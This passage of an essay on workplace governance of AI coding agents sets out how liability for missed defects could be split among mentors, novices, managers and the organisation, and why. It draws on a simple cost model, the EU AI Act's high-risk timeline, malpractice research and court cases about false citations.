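These duties cover only high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone systems in Annex III of the Act. The other main group is AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but a coding agent that changes a shop's refund rules isn't high-risk merely because its mistakes are expensive.

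The duties also don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that organisations need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### Does liability make mentors check better?

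Mentors have a stronger reason to look for defects if they are liable for the ones they miss. Naming the mentor as the liable person also settles whose job it is to check. But a mentor can avoid liability by refusing work as well as by reading it carefully, and a simple model shows how a penalty can fail.

Suppose 10% of changes contain a silent defect, and a mentor who reads a change for 30 minutes catches 57% of these defects. One in five missed defects later comes to light, and the mentor receives a penalty. Refusing a change leads to 45 minutes of arguments and complaints for the mentor. The table gives the average time the mentor spends or loses per change, with the penalty also measured in working time.

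| Size of penalty | Approve unread | Read, then decide | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 24 minutes | 40 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 60 hours | 72 minutes | 61 minutes | 45 minutes |

With the small penalty, a mentor who cares only about these costs approves everything unread. With the large one, they refuse everything. No penalty in between makes reading the cheapest choice, because reading becomes cheaper than approving unread only when both cost about 53 minutes. In general, reading can be the best choice only if:

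cost of refusing > cost of reading ÷ catch rate

If refusing lost the mentor 90 minutes, reading would lose them the least time for penalties between about 44 and 116 hours. An organisation that wants careful review therefore has to penalise unjustified refusals too, or make reading quicker and more effective. Penalties don't give an overloaded mentor more time to read. Real mentors also care about customers and colleagues, so they will often read when the model predicts they won't.

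Medicine provides some evidence that professionals respond to liability by avoiding risk. David Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania, where malpractice insurance had become expensive. Nearly all reported practising defensively, for example by ordering unnecessary tests, and 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, including by avoiding complicated patients. The doctors were describing their own behaviour when many were angry about insurance costs, so they may have exaggerated.

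Better care would justify some of this caution, but researchers have found little evidence of it. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no link between doctors' liability risk and the quality or results of their care. Insurance pays most malpractice claims, which weakens the incentive. A penalty that a mentor bears personally could have more effect, but it could also lead to more refusals.

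In *Johnson*, the judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama argued that fines and embarrassment don't deter lawyers, because otherwise there wouldn't be so many cases of false citations. The court had good reason to worry, but the earlier cases it listed don't show that fines fail to deter lawyers. The list leaves out lawyers who checked their citations because they feared a fine, and the number of cases could rise simply because more lawyers use AI.

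A more basic problem is that liability makes people check only if they think there may be something to find. The colleagues who relied on the research in *Lacey* and *Johnson* didn't know that it came from AI. They already had a professional duty to check citations, but they didn't check these. Telling them where the citations came from would have taken little effort, and it might have done more to make them check than a larger fine.

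What the mentor has to answer for probably matters too. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychological research on accountability and concluded that people think more carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to explain how they reached a decision. People who must justify a decision they have already made tend to defend it. So an organisation is likely to get better reviews by asking mentors what they checked, whether or not a defect has appeared, than by waiting for a defect and then asking why they missed it.

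### Where to put the liability

Making the mentor solely liable is simple and makes it clear who answers for an error. It is fair when the mentor controls how much work arrives and can refuse any of it without penalty, but few employees have that much control. Sole liability also gives the novice little reason to check the work and the manager little reason to limit the number of novices. If capable people then decline to become mentors, the role may go to those who worry least about signing off on work.

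Sharing the duty works better if each person answers for a named part. The novice could answer for running the agreed tests and reporting what the agent did, the mentor for judging the riskiest parts of the change, and the manager for the mentor's workload. This follows Thompson's approach, since each person answers for what they could control. Dividing the duty can leave gaps, so somebody also has to answer for the whole result. As *Johnson* shows, the arrangement also needs a step that reveals when someone hasn't done their part. A review system could block a change until it receives the test results and the mentor's notes.

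If the organisation bears the financial loss, the people who set deadlines, hire mentors and decide how many agents a novice may run have an incentive to prevent errors. In many legal systems, an employer already has to compensate outsiders for its employees' negligence at work. The organisation can also spread a loss that would ruin one person. Amazon took a similar view when it blamed its own systems for letting one engineer's mistake spread. However, a company may treat the payments as a cost of doing business, or pay them and then dismiss the mentor.

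The most defensible arrangement combines the last two. The organisation pays for the harm, and individuals face discipline for skipping a named duty that they had the time and authority to perform, whether or not a defect got through. A mentor who approved changes unread despite having time to read them would be disciplined even if no incident followed, while a mentor who did the agreed review and missed a difficult defect would have to explain the miss but would not be fined.

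This arrangement needs a rule for overload, or the mentor will still take the blame for errors they had no time to catch. A mentor who runs out of review time could record which changes they haven't read and pass the decision to a manager. The manager could then delay those changes, find another reviewer or release them, and would answer for that choice by name. A manager might press the mentor not to use the rule, so the organisation should count how often each mentor uses it, and find out why if a mentor with six novices never reports being short of time.
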